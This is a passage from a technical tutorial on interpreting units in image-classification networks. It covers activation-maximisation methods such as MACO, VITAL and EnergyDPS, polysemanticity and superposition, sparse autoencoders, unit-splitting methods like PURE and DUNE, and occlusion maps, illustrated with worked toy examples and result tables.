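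All 19 units in the study were class units, including those for the Kerry blue terrier and the giant schnauzer. Someone who recognises a terrier in the optimised image can choose the copy in which the terrier is visible. The result is therefore only weak evidence that MACO helps with hidden units, which have no class name to guess.

### VITAL: matching the statistics of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) creates an image whose activations inside the network resemble those of real reference photographs, instead of maximising the unit's activation. For a class unit, the references are 50 random training photographs of that class. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 small patches, each from a different training photograph, that activate the unit most.

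For each channel, the program sorts the activations at all positions and compares the sorted list with the average sorted list of the references. Suppose a channel has four positions and the reference list is 0, 0, 1, 6, so its pattern normally occurs once. The generated image gives 5, 0, 4, 3, as if it contained three copies. Matching by rank sets the targets for these positions at 6, 0, 1, 0, and the mean squared error is (1 + 0 + 9 + 9)/4 = 4.75. Reducing the error strengthens the first copy and weakens the other two. VITAL uses this matching to avoid the repeated fragments that fill many optimised images.

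Matching also copies irrelevant features that the references share. For example, patches that excite a beak unit may contain grass, because birds often stand on it. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much it contributed to the unit's activation.

They checked the class images by giving each one first to the network it came from and then to CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text. The table lists the percentage of images that each network assigned to the right class. The photographs are ones that the original network had classified correctly.

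| Network | Judge | 2017 method | MACO | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Same network | 21.3 | 29.4 | 99.9 | – |
| ResNet50 | CLIP | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | Same network | 25.3 | 44.3 | 99.8 | – |
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | CLIP | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 (transformer) | Same network | 17.0 | 24.9 | 89.6 | – |
| ViT-L-32 (transformer) | CLIP | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

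VITAL has an unusual advantage for class units because it starts with photographs of the right class. Its standard version never uses the class score, so scrambling the weights of the ResNet's final layer would not change the class pictures. The terrier pictures, for example, show which features of terrier photographs the earlier layers respond to, but they are poor evidence about the terrier unit itself.

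Hidden units provide a fairer test. Görgün and colleagues took 90 of them in ResNet50 and compared the generated images with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. A VITAL image produced a higher activation than a random photograph from this set about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for MACO and 31 per cent for the 2017 method. MACO and the 2017 method are designed to maximise activation, yet their images usually activated the units less than these photographs did, perhaps because their constraints were too tight for these units or the searches stopped too early.

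VITAL depends on its reference images. When the researchers mixed 20 photographs from outside the class into the reference set, the share of optimised images that CLIP recognised fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent, but the original network still recognised 99.9 per cent. A network's ability to classify its own optimised images is therefore an insensitive measure of their quality.

In a user study with 58 people, VITAL received roughly ten times as many high ratings as the other methods. In one part, participants judged how well a hidden unit's picture matched the photograph crops that excited the unit most. VITAL was likely to do well here because it builds its pictures from such crops. In a more convincing part, participants described class images in their own words without seeing the class name. The median text similarity between their descriptions and the true name was more than 0.2 higher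 for VITAL than for the other methods.

A second study, with 42 people, used a task like the one in the MACO study and included nine hidden units. Participants were right 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the 2017 method, so the methods differed much less on this task than in the ratings.

VITAL has trouble with complex scenes such as an ambulance or a vacuum cleaner, and its image of a Persian cat has an unrealistic structure. Sorting is a likely cause, because a sorted list records how often and how strongly a pattern occurs, but not where. An ear in the wrong place therefore adds little to the error.

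### How far the methods work on vision transformers

Zhu and Cangelosi optimised images in the Fourier basis for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The images for the ladybird class showed red and black spots in all four models. The transformer's images were more abstract and diffuse, without clear boundaries between objects.

In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used MACO to optimise an image for each of 1,000 photographs, maximising the summed activation of the six units that contributed most to the network's classification of the photograph. They then checked whether the network assigned the optimised image to the same class as the photograph. ResNet-50 did so 92 per cent of the time and the transformer only 11 per cent. When they targeted the features of a sparse autoencoder instead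 of the transformer's own units, the transformer's figure rose to 99 per cent.

Both transformer tests used the same version of MACO, so the regulariser cannot be the whole problem. Single units in a transformer may be poor targets. For ResNet-50, the autoencoder lowered the figure to 83 per cent. These percentages measure only what the network recognises, so an image can pass the test without making sense to a person.

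The figures for MACO on residual networks are hard to reconcile. Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet50 recognised 29 per cent of its own MACO images, while Yamauchi and colleagues found 92 per cent, and Fel and colleagues reported high recognition even by other classifiers. The three groups used different targets and settings, and Fel's images were larger. Researchers who propose a new method also have less reason to tune a rival method carefully, so the ranking of these methods is less certain than it appears in any one paper.

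### Searching inside an image generator

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) made early use of a much stronger image prior, a generator network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. It had been trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations in one layer of CaffeNet. During training, a second network learned to tell the reconstructions from real photographs, and the generator learned to make this difficult.

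The program then changes the code and never touches the pixels directly:

y* = arg max [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

G(y) is the picture the generator makes from code y. The gradient runs back from the unit to the picture, then through the generator to the code. Nguyen and colleagues used λ = 0.005 and kept each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs.

Codes from a fully connected layer produced coherent objects, while codes from convolutional layers produced repeated fragments. A fully connected layer receives input from the whole image, so its activations can represent how many objects there are and where they are. The pictures were the most realistic of their time, and they showed that one hidden unit in a scene classifier responded to people on television as well as to television screens.

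The generator did not produce good human or animal faces for hidden units, which is a serious drawback when studying dog detectors. Image quality also fell when the target network was InceptionV1 or a ResNet instead of CaffeNet. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated the neuron, so a recognisable image does not show that the search went well.

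Newer methods mostly use diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can create a new image by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in many small steps. Many such models also take a text prompt that steers the result. *Diffexplainer* (2024) and *DEXTER* (2025) both search for a prompt whose images excite the target. In the notation of Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, they look for

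c* = arg max E[s(x)], with x drawn from p(x | c)

where c is the prompt in numerical form and s(x) is the activation. A prompt can easily describe a beagle, and Zhou and colleagues think this is why the approach can succeed on class units. A hidden unit may respond to a certain curve at a certain angle, or to a texture without a name. If no prompt produces that pattern reliably, the search will settle on something else that excites the unit less specifically.

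### EnergyDPS: sampling instead of maximising

Zhou and colleagues replace the single best image with a whole collection. Let p(x) be the probability of image x under a model of natural images. They look for new probabilities q(x) that stay as close as possible to p while raising the average activation to a chosen level m. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log[q(x)/p(x)]

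There are two conditions: Σ q(x)s(x) = m, and Σ q(x) = 1. Adding a multiplier for each, β and c, and setting the derivative with respect to every q(x) to zero gives

log[q(x)/p(x)] + 1 − βs(x) + c = 0

Solving for q(x) gives p(x) · exp(βs(x)) · exp(−1 − c). The last factor is the same for every image and only makes the probabilities sum to one, so

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

With β = 0, the collection consists of ordinary images. As β grows, images that excite the unit become more common in it, and in the limit only the image that excites the unit most remains.

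That maximum can be untypical. Suppose 90 per cent of natural images give a unit an activation of 0, 9.99 per cent show dogs and give 3, and 0.01 per cent show odd patterns and give 6. With β = 1, the three groups have weights of about 0.90, 2.01 and 0.04, so dogs make up 68 per cent of the new collection and odd patterns 1.4 per cent. Activation maximisation would return an odd pattern, although nearly all the images that activate the unit show dogs.

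As Zhou and colleagues point out, maximising the penalised activation a(x) − λR(x) means finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). Every penalty therefore acts as an image prior, if a crude one. But when images have many pixels, the most probable image can be unlike almost all images drawn from that distribution, so adding a penalty does not ensure a typical image. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but almost every actual sequence has about 600 heads.

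EnergyDPS draws samples from q with a diffusion model. At each denoising step, it estimates what the finished image will look like, calculates how changing the current image would affect the activation, and adjusts the image slightly to raise the activation. This needs no text prompt, but it is slower and uses more memory than ordinary optimisation.

In a blinded study, raters saw four images from each method and scored from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a theme. Averaged over 100 targets, the human scores were 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for *Diffexplainer*. Two AI raters also scored EnergyDPS highest. Zhou and colleagues had tuned all three methods to reach similar activations, so EnergyDPS did not score higher by sacrificing activation for better-looking images.

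The targets were features of a sparse autoencoder trained on DINOv3, a network that learns from images without labels, rather than neurons of a classifier. Autoencoder features may be easier to depict because training makes them respond more selectively. There were only four human raters. Above all, a high score means that the four images have a clear common theme, which could be wrong for the feature, so an image model that produced four clear images of dogs for every target would also score well.

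### Vis-Lens: editing a photograph without a search

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, go further and do without optimising each image. Their system, Vis-Lens, starts from photographs whose effect on the target is already known. It converts each photograph into a CLIP embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that summarises its content, and trains a small network to compress that list. The training pulls photographs that strongly excite the target towards one centre and those that strongly suppress it towards another. To create a new image, the program moves the compressed code z of a photograph towards the exciting centre μ:

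z′ = αμ + (1 − α)z

It then expands z′ into a CLIP embedding, from which a diffusion model draws the picture.

Zhao and colleagues developed Vis-Lens mainly for regions of the human brain. They compared it with BrainACTIV, an earlier method that moves the embedding along a straight line. In a model of brain activity, Vis-Lens lowered the predicted response more than BrainACTIV did in all seven regions compared, but raised it more in only three, with one tie. They show only two example units from artificial networks. One, in a ResNet-50 trained without labels, seemed to respond to green plants and insects. The other was in a vision transformer, and its theme was unclear.

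Vis-Lens learns from photographs that excite a unit and never follows the unit's gradient to the pixels. It therefore loses one of the main advantages of activation maximisation, which helps separate what excites a unit from what merely appears alongside it. If dogs and tennis balls often appear together, Vis-Lens can learn to generate both, even if only one excites the unit. Zhao and colleagues also warn that biases in CLIP and the diffusion model may carry over into the generated images.

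### When the dog comes from the image model

With a strong image prior, a convincing dog may come from the image model and not from the unit. The invented unit D from the first section shows how. It detects two dark spots above a third, and has an activation of 8 for dog faces and for bowling balls with their holes turned to the camera. Under the formula for q,

q(dog)/q(ball) = [p(dog)/p(ball)] · exp(β(8 − 8)) = p(dog)/p(ball)

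The activation no longer appears in the equation. If the image model produces 100 dog faces for every such bowling ball, the samples for D will have the same ratio, however large β is. The samples show fur, ears and a tongue because photographs with three dark spots in that arrangement usually show dogs.

Zhou and colleagues showed something similar with a real feature. They also guided the diffusion model with a second score, which measured how well the image matched a fixed text prompt. As they raised the second score, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the content of the images changed markedly. Very different images can excite a feature about equally, so the second score determined which appeared. Zhou and colleagues accept that a prior based on natural images may also hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

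Nguyen and colleagues tested their generator directly with three networks, each trained on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered photographs had their quarters rearranged at random for the first network, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. The generator had learned only from normal photographs, but its pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, false colours and washed-out detail. This shows that the unit can override a strong prior. However, the alterations were drastic and affected whole classes, so the experiment does not rule out that the generator adds an ear or a patch of fur that makes no difference to the activation.

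That check requires a specially trained network, but other checks work on any existing unit. A researcher can run the image model with β = 0, or use it to maximise randomly chosen units in the same layer, and count the pictures that contain dogs. If a third of them do, a dog in the target unit's picture is weak evidence that the unit responds to dogs. The researcher can also repeat the search with the 2017 recipe, which has no learned tendency to produce dogs. For D it should produce three dark spots and no fur.

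The most direct test is to edit the finished picture and measure the activation again. If a researcher paints over the fur and ears of D's dog and the activation stays near 8, those parts came from the image model. If painting over one of the spots lowers the activation, that spot was part of what the unit detects.

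## Looking for more than one meaning

An optimised image can be accurate in every detail and still show only half of what excites a unit. Take a unit that responds to either of two patterns, u and v:

a(x) = max(u · x, v · x)

Here u · x adds up the pixel values, each multiplied by the matching value in u, so it is large when the image resembles u. Suppose u and v are perpendicular (u · v = 0) and x is kept at length 1. If the starting image resembles u slightly more than v, the gradient is u. A step then adds ηu to the image, which raises u · x by η‖u‖² and leaves v · x unchanged. Rescaling shrinks both by the same factor, so u · x stays larger and the search ends at a multiple of u. A starting image that resembles v more likewise leads to a multiple of v.

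With u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), starting at (0.8, 0.6) leads to (1, 0), and starting at (0.6, 0.8) leads to (0, 1). No run ends at an even mixture, because (0.71, 0.71) has an activation of 0.71, compared with 1 for either pattern alone.

Here, half of all random starts lead to each pattern, so a few restarts would reveal both. For real units, the split may be less even. If only one start in twenty leads to v, nine runs will miss it 63 per cent of the time. Even when a run finds v, a researcher who keeps only the image with the highest activation will discard v if it excites the unit slightly less than u.

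### Several views of one thing, or several things

A multifaceted unit responds to several appearances. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, give the example of an output unit for grocery stores, which has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shop front seen from the car park. A polysemantic unit responds to unrelated things, such as cat faces and car fronts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, count polysemantic units as a special case of multifaceted ones. Their example of a multifaceted unit that is not polysemantic is one that responds to dog heads facing either way.

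The difference matters for labelling because "grocery store" is a fair name for everything the first unit responds to, whereas "cat face" would leave out half of what activates the second. But people can disagree about what counts as unrelated. Nguyen and colleagues found a hidden unit whose optimised image looked like a turtle combined with a scuba diver. Its 15 top-activating photographs also included whales and sharks, so they suggested "something underwater" as a label. They tried two methods that trace an activation back to the pixels, but couldn't establish whether the unit merges several detectors or responds to one abstract property.

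### Starting from clusters of photographs

Since the starting image can decide which pattern appears, Nguyen and colleagues choose the starting images deliberately. For an output unit such as bell pepper, they take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class and proceed as follows:

1. Run each photograph through the network and record the 4,096 activations in the last hidden layer.
2. Compress each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most.
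3. Place the photographs on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that puts similar lists close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each photograph to the nearest of ten centres and adjusts the centres until they settle.
5. Average the 15 photographs nearest each centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximisation from each average.

For a hidden unit, they start from the 1,000 photographs that excite it most out of 50,000.

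The pictures for the bell pepper unit showed a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. In the network's first two layers, the pictures for one unit hardly differed. From the third layer on, they differed in rotation and colour, and in later layers they showed different numbers and kinds of objects.

Nguyen and colleagues also started from blends of two photographs from different clusters. The result usually resembled one cluster or the other and was rarely a hybrid, much as in the two-pattern example. Some starting images had no lasting influence. A stuffed pepper turned into a whole one, and for one hidden unit a photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog. This is good evidence that dogs excite the unit strongly, but there may be a weaker second pattern that the optimisation could not reach from either image.

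The researcher sets the number of clusters by hand, which is a weakness of the method because ten clusters give ten pictures whether the unit has two facets or thirty. The averages also carry over colours and layout from the photographs, including any background that several of them share.

### Optimising several images to differ

*Feature Visualization* describes a remedy that needs no photographs. The program optimises several images at once and rewards them for differing from one another. To compare images, it borrows a measure from style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the style of another. For each image, it calculates a Gram matrix from the channels of a layer:

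G(i, j) = Σ A(i, p) · A(j, p), summed over positions p

A(i, p) is the activation of channel i at position p, so G(i, j) is large when channels i and j are active in the same places. The diversity term compares the Gram matrices of every pair of images m and n, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers:

C = − Σ G_m · G_n / (‖G_m‖ ‖G_n‖), summed over all m and all n ≠ m

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists are in the same proportions and 0 when they are perpendicular. The program maximises the images' total activation plus λC, where λ sets the weight of the diversity term.

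In a layer with two channels and two positions, the similarity is 0 if only channel 1 is active in one image and only channel 2 in the other. It is 1 if both images contain the same pattern in different places, because the sum over positions discards location. Moving an eye to another corner therefore doesn't make the images less similar. The similarity does depend on which channels are active at the same position. An image with both channels active at one position has a similarity of 0.71 to an image with a different channel active at each position.

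The term can bring out a weaker pattern. Suppose pattern u gives an activation of 1, pattern v gives 0.8, and the two share no channels. Two images of u have a total activation of 2 and a C of −2, since the sum counts each pair twice. One image of each has a total of 1.8 and a C of 0, so this pair scores higher when λ exceeds 0.1. But the term also rewards differences that are irrelevant to the unit. A stray eye that leaves the activation unchanged still raises the score by making two images less alike, and *Feature Visualization* warns of this kind of artefact.

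Unit 4a:143, the fur detector from the first section, is the best-known case in which diverse images corrected a label. Its ordinary optimised image resembles a dog's head because it contains eyes and only downward-curving edges. The diverse images all contained fur, but some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. Photographs, including the one of the spoon, broadly confirmed that the unit detects fur. A response to a spoon is easier to explain if the unit detects fur-like texture than if it detects dogs' heads.

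For unit 5a:9, the diverse images showed several types of ball but did not cleanly separate footballs from golf balls or tennis balls. This is because the program only has to make the images different, which it can do by mixing types in unnatural ways. Clusters of photographs separate such types better.

### Unit 4e:55 and the possibility of a shared feature

The diverse images for unit 4e:55 show cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues say it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They deny that the unit detects some subtle property that cats and cars share, because its images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

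That argument rests on what people can see in the pictures, so a sceptic could reply that eyes and headlights are both pairs of shiny round shapes. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) tested this kind of objection on another unit, channel 9 in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet. It responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If one shared feature caused both responses, the same connections should produce both.

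The connections in question are kernels, the small grids of weights that link one channel to a channel in the next layer. Hamblin and colleagues scored each kernel by its importance to the unit's activation on the terrier photographs:

S = average of |z · ∂a/∂z| over positions

where z is the kernel's output. They removed the lowest-scoring kernels, keeping between 50 and 0.5 per cent of those that lead to the unit, and then did the same for the cylinders. As they removed more kernels, the terrier version lost its response to cylinders sooner than its response to terriers, and the cylinder version did the reverse. The two versions used much the same kernels in the first layer and diverged after that. As a control, Hamblin and colleagues divided the mixed photographs at random into two halves and repeated the procedure. This time the two versions did not separate.

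This is strong evidence against a shared feature in that unit, but weaker evidence about units in general, because Hamblin and colleagues picked the unit for its clearly clustered photographs. They also trained the network with a penalty that favours few connections, which may make separate pathways more likely.

A unit can have separate pathways without being polysemantic. Hamblin and colleagues applied the same procedure to a unit that detects concentric circles and found separate pathways for arcs at different angles, which shared fewer than a tenth of their kernels. Those arcs are clearly related. Even when the pathways are clear, people still have to judge whether two patterns belong together.

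### Superposition

To explain polysemantic units, *Zoom In* starts with a car detector in block 4c of InceptionV1 that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping it in a pure car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, meaning that a layer represents more features than it has units by spreading some of them across units with other roles.

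A made-up layer shows how this can work. Unit P has an activation of 1 for a pug, unit H has an activation of 1 for a husky, and a car gives 1 in both. The next layer can recover all three:

pug = ReLU(P − H)
husky = ReLU(H − P)
car = ReLU(P + H − 1)

For a pug, P is 1 and H is 0, so the three formulas give 1, 0 and 0. For a car, they give 0, 0 and 1. Two units can therefore represent three features without error, as long as only one feature appears at a time. A pug and a husky at the same position would register as a car. Someone who studies P by itself will find that it responds to pugs and cars, but examining the pictures will not reveal what they have in common.

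Such arrangements are easier in large layers. A layer of n units has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Features that rarely occur together can lie along these directions with little interference.

In the car example, the network already had a pure car unit, so the mixed units in the next layer can't be the result of a failure to tell cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues believe that mixing saves units for more important tasks. This is plausible, but we can't tell from one traced circuit how often it happens.

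Superposition makes it much harder to follow a network's calculations. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

### Units, random directions and rotations

If a layer spreads its representation of cars across units that also respond to dogs, a weighted combination of those units may respond to cars more selectively than any one of them. *Zoom In* therefore treats such combinations, or directions, as the basic objects, with single units as a special case. This leaves open whether single units deserve special attention.

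*Feature Visualization* reports two early studies with different findings. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that random directions seemed just as meaningful as single units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues found in 2017 that single units were interpretable more often than random directions. They ran the experiment with 256 rotated channels mentioned in the first section.

The logic of a rotation is easiest to see with two units, D for dogs and C for cars. Turning them by 45 degrees gives two new channels:

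(D + C)/√2 and (C − D)/√2

Adding and subtracting the new channels recovers D and C, so the rotation loses no information. But the first new channel responds to both dogs and cars. Rotating a whole layer reduced the number of interpretable channels, so the original units must have been more meaningful than other directions. Otherwise, the number should have stayed about the same. The difference is probably because the ReLU acts on each unit separately, so training does not treat all directions alike.

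The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the photographs that activated each direction most strongly, and people easily find a theme in a handful of pictures. Bau and colleagues used a stricter test, a scoring method called Network Dissection, to count matches with a fixed list of labelled concepts. The trials of random directions by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, described earlier, fit both results.

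### Finding directions with sparse autoencoders

Random directions are a poor way to search for features. A sparse autoencoder learns directions from the activations themselves. It approximates a layer's list of activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

where b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is. There are usually more features than units. Training reduces the error of the approximation and, in the common version, also a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations, which keeps most of them at zero.

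In the pug and husky layer, a car produces the activations (1, 1). An autoencoder could describe this as one pug plus one husky, with a penalty of 2. If it had a separate car feature with the length-1 direction (0.71, 0.71), it could describe the car with that feature alone, at an activation of 1.41, and the penalty would fall to 1.41. The penalty therefore favours giving cars a separate direction, provided they are common enough to justify using a feature for them.

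In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network, with two to eight times as many features as units. One polysemantic unit, 3b:359, responds to curves in two very different orientations. It split mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a leftover that responds to both. Gorton suspected that the leftover was a mistake of the autoencoder and trained two more with a stronger penalty. The leftover weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger, which is consistent with that suspicion.

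Another unit, 3b:376, responds to object boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. It appeared to split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Gorton also found curve detectors for orientations that no single unit covers. The paper presents these cases as examples and does not measure how often the method succeeds.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) has since explained the new curve detectors differently, arguing that the curve units and the autoencoder's curve features are both fragments of one continuous structure. In the simplest version of this idea, a layer stores the orientation θ of a curve as two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. A detector for orientation φ is then the direction (cos φ, sin φ), and its output is cos(θ − φ). One could define any number of such detectors, and all of them would use the same two numbers. Filling the gaps between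 curve units would then only require choosing more values of φ.

Fel and colleagues therefore look for small blocks of directions, typically two to four dimensions per concept. On artificial data made by adding up circles, spheres and other shapes, their methods recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53 per cent for a standard sparse autoencoder. They designed the data to match the methods' assumptions, so the test shows that the methods work when features have this form. Blocks also described the real activations of DINOv3 more compactly than single directions did, which is better evidence that many features have this form.

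### Splitting one unit into purer parts

Other researchers keep the unit and try to separate its meanings. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assume that different meanings reach a unit through different units in the layer below. For each of the 100 photographs that excite the unit most, they calculate the contribution of every lower unit i:

Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂a/∂Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the activation of the lower unit. They then divide the 100 lists of contributions into two clusters with k-means. Each cluster becomes a "virtual" unit, and a new photograph goes to the virtual unit whose cluster centre is closest. The network itself stays as it was.

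One unit split into "hairy dog" and "maze" in this way. In ResNet-50, unit 696 in the layer before the output split into one group for dog faces and another for text or horizontal lines. To test the method more broadly, Dreyer and colleagues cropped the photographs to the relevant part and compared the crops using CLIP, without human judges. Crops should be similar within a cluster and different between clusters. *PURE* did better on this test than clustering the photographs by the activations in the unit's own layer, and nearly as well as clustering the crops by appearance with DINOv2, another image network.

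The same measure gives a rough idea of how common polysemantic units are. According to *PURE*, splitting the photographs made a large difference for a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 units in that layer, and a much smaller difference for most of the others. This could be an underestimate, because the measure covers only the top 100 photographs, and a unit that responds strongly to dogs and moderately to ketchup bottles would look pure.

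Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, go further and divide the unit's weights, so that each part becomes a working unit. Imagine a unit with a weight of 2 from a snout detector, 3 from a wheel detector and 1 from an edge detector. A dog activates the snout and edge detectors at 1, which contributes 2 + 1 = 3. A car activates the wheel and edge detectors, which contributes 3 + 1 = 4. *DUNE* clusters such patterns of contributions and assigns each weight to the cluster where it clearly matters most. Weights without a clear owner are shared equally:

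dog part: 2, 0, 0.5
car part: 0, 3, 0.5

A dog now gives 2.5 in the first part and 0.5 in the second, and a car gives 0.5 and 3.5. The parts always add up to the original value, so the network's output doesn't change. The clustering method, HDBSCAN, sets the number of clusters automatically.

Bağcı and colleagues compared *DUNE* with sparse autoencoders and other methods on DINOv2. Coherence is the average similarity of the 100 images that activate a part most. Predictability is the correlation between a part's real activations and those predicted from a single concept. For the paired comparisons, three AI models chose which of two sets of images had the clearer theme. The last column shows how well the network classifies ImageNet photographs with each method in place.

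| Method | Coherence (%) | Predictability (%) | Comparisons won (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 42.8 | 84.3 |
| Semi-NMF (a simpler decomposition) | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 55.8 | 81.3 |
| Matching-pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 57.0 | 82.9 |
| *DUNE* | 64.9 | 34.1 | 66.9 | 84.3 |

*DUNE* has the best overall balance, and its accuracy is mathematically guaranteed. Its lead in predictability is small, though, and the AI judges preferred Semi-NMF. Splitting the weights at random did much worse than *DUNE*, so the gains don't come only from having more units. On a transformer trained with ImageNet labels, which is closer to the classifiers discussed here, *DUNE* won 79 per cent of its comparisons, while the original units won 40 per cent of theirs.

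Even so, a predictability of 34 per cent is low, meaning that one concept explains only a modest part of what a typical *DUNE* part does across ordinary images. Unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, the parts can also take negative values and are rarely exactly zero. Because *DUNE* treats every unit separately, it may produce many copies of the same part, such as a dog detector.

In one configuration, *DUNE* split 673 of the 768 units in a DINOv2 layer, a far larger share than the few hundred out of 2,048 that *PURE* split. The two methods were applied to different networks, and *DUNE* collects many more examples per unit, up to 400,000 image patches in its main test. Neither method can distinguish a polysemantic unit from a multifaceted one. Both might split a unit for dog heads in two if it had separate inputs for left-facing and right-facing heads, so the count of 673 is not an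 estimate of how many units have unrelated meanings.

### Selectivity and model size

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* that only some units are purer in larger networks. If superposition results from a shortage of units, one might expect this of units in general. They studied "Rosetta neurons", which are units with close counterparts in independently trained networks. Two units count as counterparts if each is the other's best match, judged by how well their activations correlate on the same images. The vision models had between about 80 million and 5 billion parameters.

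The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as N^α, where N is the total number of units and α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. A network with ten times as many units therefore has about three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, but they make up only a third to a half as large a share of its units.

To measure selectivity, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, the 20 images that most activated each unit and asked whether they shared a single visual feature. They tested five groups of 100 Rosetta neurons and five matching groups of other units at each size of OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP. As model size increased, the share of units judged to have one meaning rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the other units.

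Their proposed explanation treats clean representation as a limited resource. Rank the features by importance, with the feature at rank r having importance r^−β and β greater than 1. Let s(r) measure how cleanly some unit represents that feature. The network then maximises

Σ r^−β · log(1 + s(r)), subject to Σ s(r) ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a clean feature cleaner brings ever smaller gains. At the best allocation, s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1 up to a cut-off rank r₀, and zero beyond it. Adding these values up gives a total roughly proportional to r₀^β. Since the budget is κN, the cut-off r₀ grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than the number of units. Features inside the cut-off become cleaner as N grows, while the other features remain mixed. The observed α corresponds to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

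The formula reproduces the trend, but it assumes that there are more features than units at every size. The selectivity ratings also cover only each unit's 20 strongest images, so they miss whatever excites it moderately. None of the vision models was a classic ImageNet classifier such as InceptionV1. *PURE* hints at the same trend in classifiers, since units in the small ResNet-34 seemed less polysemantic than those in ResNet-101, but it leaves a proper comparison to later work. If the pattern holds for classifiers, a one-word label is less likely to fit a unit picked at random from a larger network, even though the network contains more units that such a label fits.

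## Altering photographs to see what the unit needs

When the photographs that activate a unit most show dogs with tennis balls, a researcher can cover the ball, run the photograph through the network again and see whether the activation falls. This experiment needs no gradient or image prior, and it leaves most of the photograph unchanged. However, the unit may respond to the patch that covers the ball.

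### Covering a photograph piece by piece

In occlusion, a program places a patch, often a plain grey square, at position p in the photograph and calculates

drop(p) = a(x) − a(xₚ)

where x is the original photograph and xₚ is the copy with the patch at p. It then moves the patch a few pixels and repeats the calculation until it has covered every part of the image. The drops form a map. A large positive drop means that the covered part helped to excite the unit, and a negative one means that covering it raised the activation. If the patches overlap, each pixel can take the average drop of all the patches that covered it.

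Unlike a saliency map, an occlusion map measures the effect of covering a whole region of the image with a patch, and requires a separate forward pass for each patch position.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 8 for a photograph of a dog with a ball in its mouth. We divide the photograph into nine squares and cover one at a time. The table shows how much the activation drops for each covered square, using invented numbers.

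| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.2 | 5.1 (eyes) | 0.3 |
| Centre | 0.1 | 3.4 (nose) | 0.4 |
| Bottom | 0.0 | −0.6 (ball) | 0.1 |

Covering the eyes lowers the activation to 2.9, and covering the nose lowers it to 4.6. Covering the ball raises it to 8.6, so the ball is probably not what excites the unit here. The nine drops add up to 9.0, which is more than the original activation of 8. The two numbers don't have to match, because a unit can have a negative bias, or respond more strongly to two features together than the sum of its responses to each alone.

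The map shows where the important regions are, but not what matters about them. Unit D, the invented example from the first section, needs only three dark spots but could produce much the same map. Occluded photographs also make good test questions for people, as in the experiments of Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021).

### Zeiler and Fergus's Pomeranian

In the best-known early example, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over three photographs shown to a modified AlexNet. For each photograph, they chose the channel in the last convolutional layer that responded most strongly to the uncovered image. At every position of the square, they recorded that channel's total activation, the probability of the correct class and the network's most probable class.

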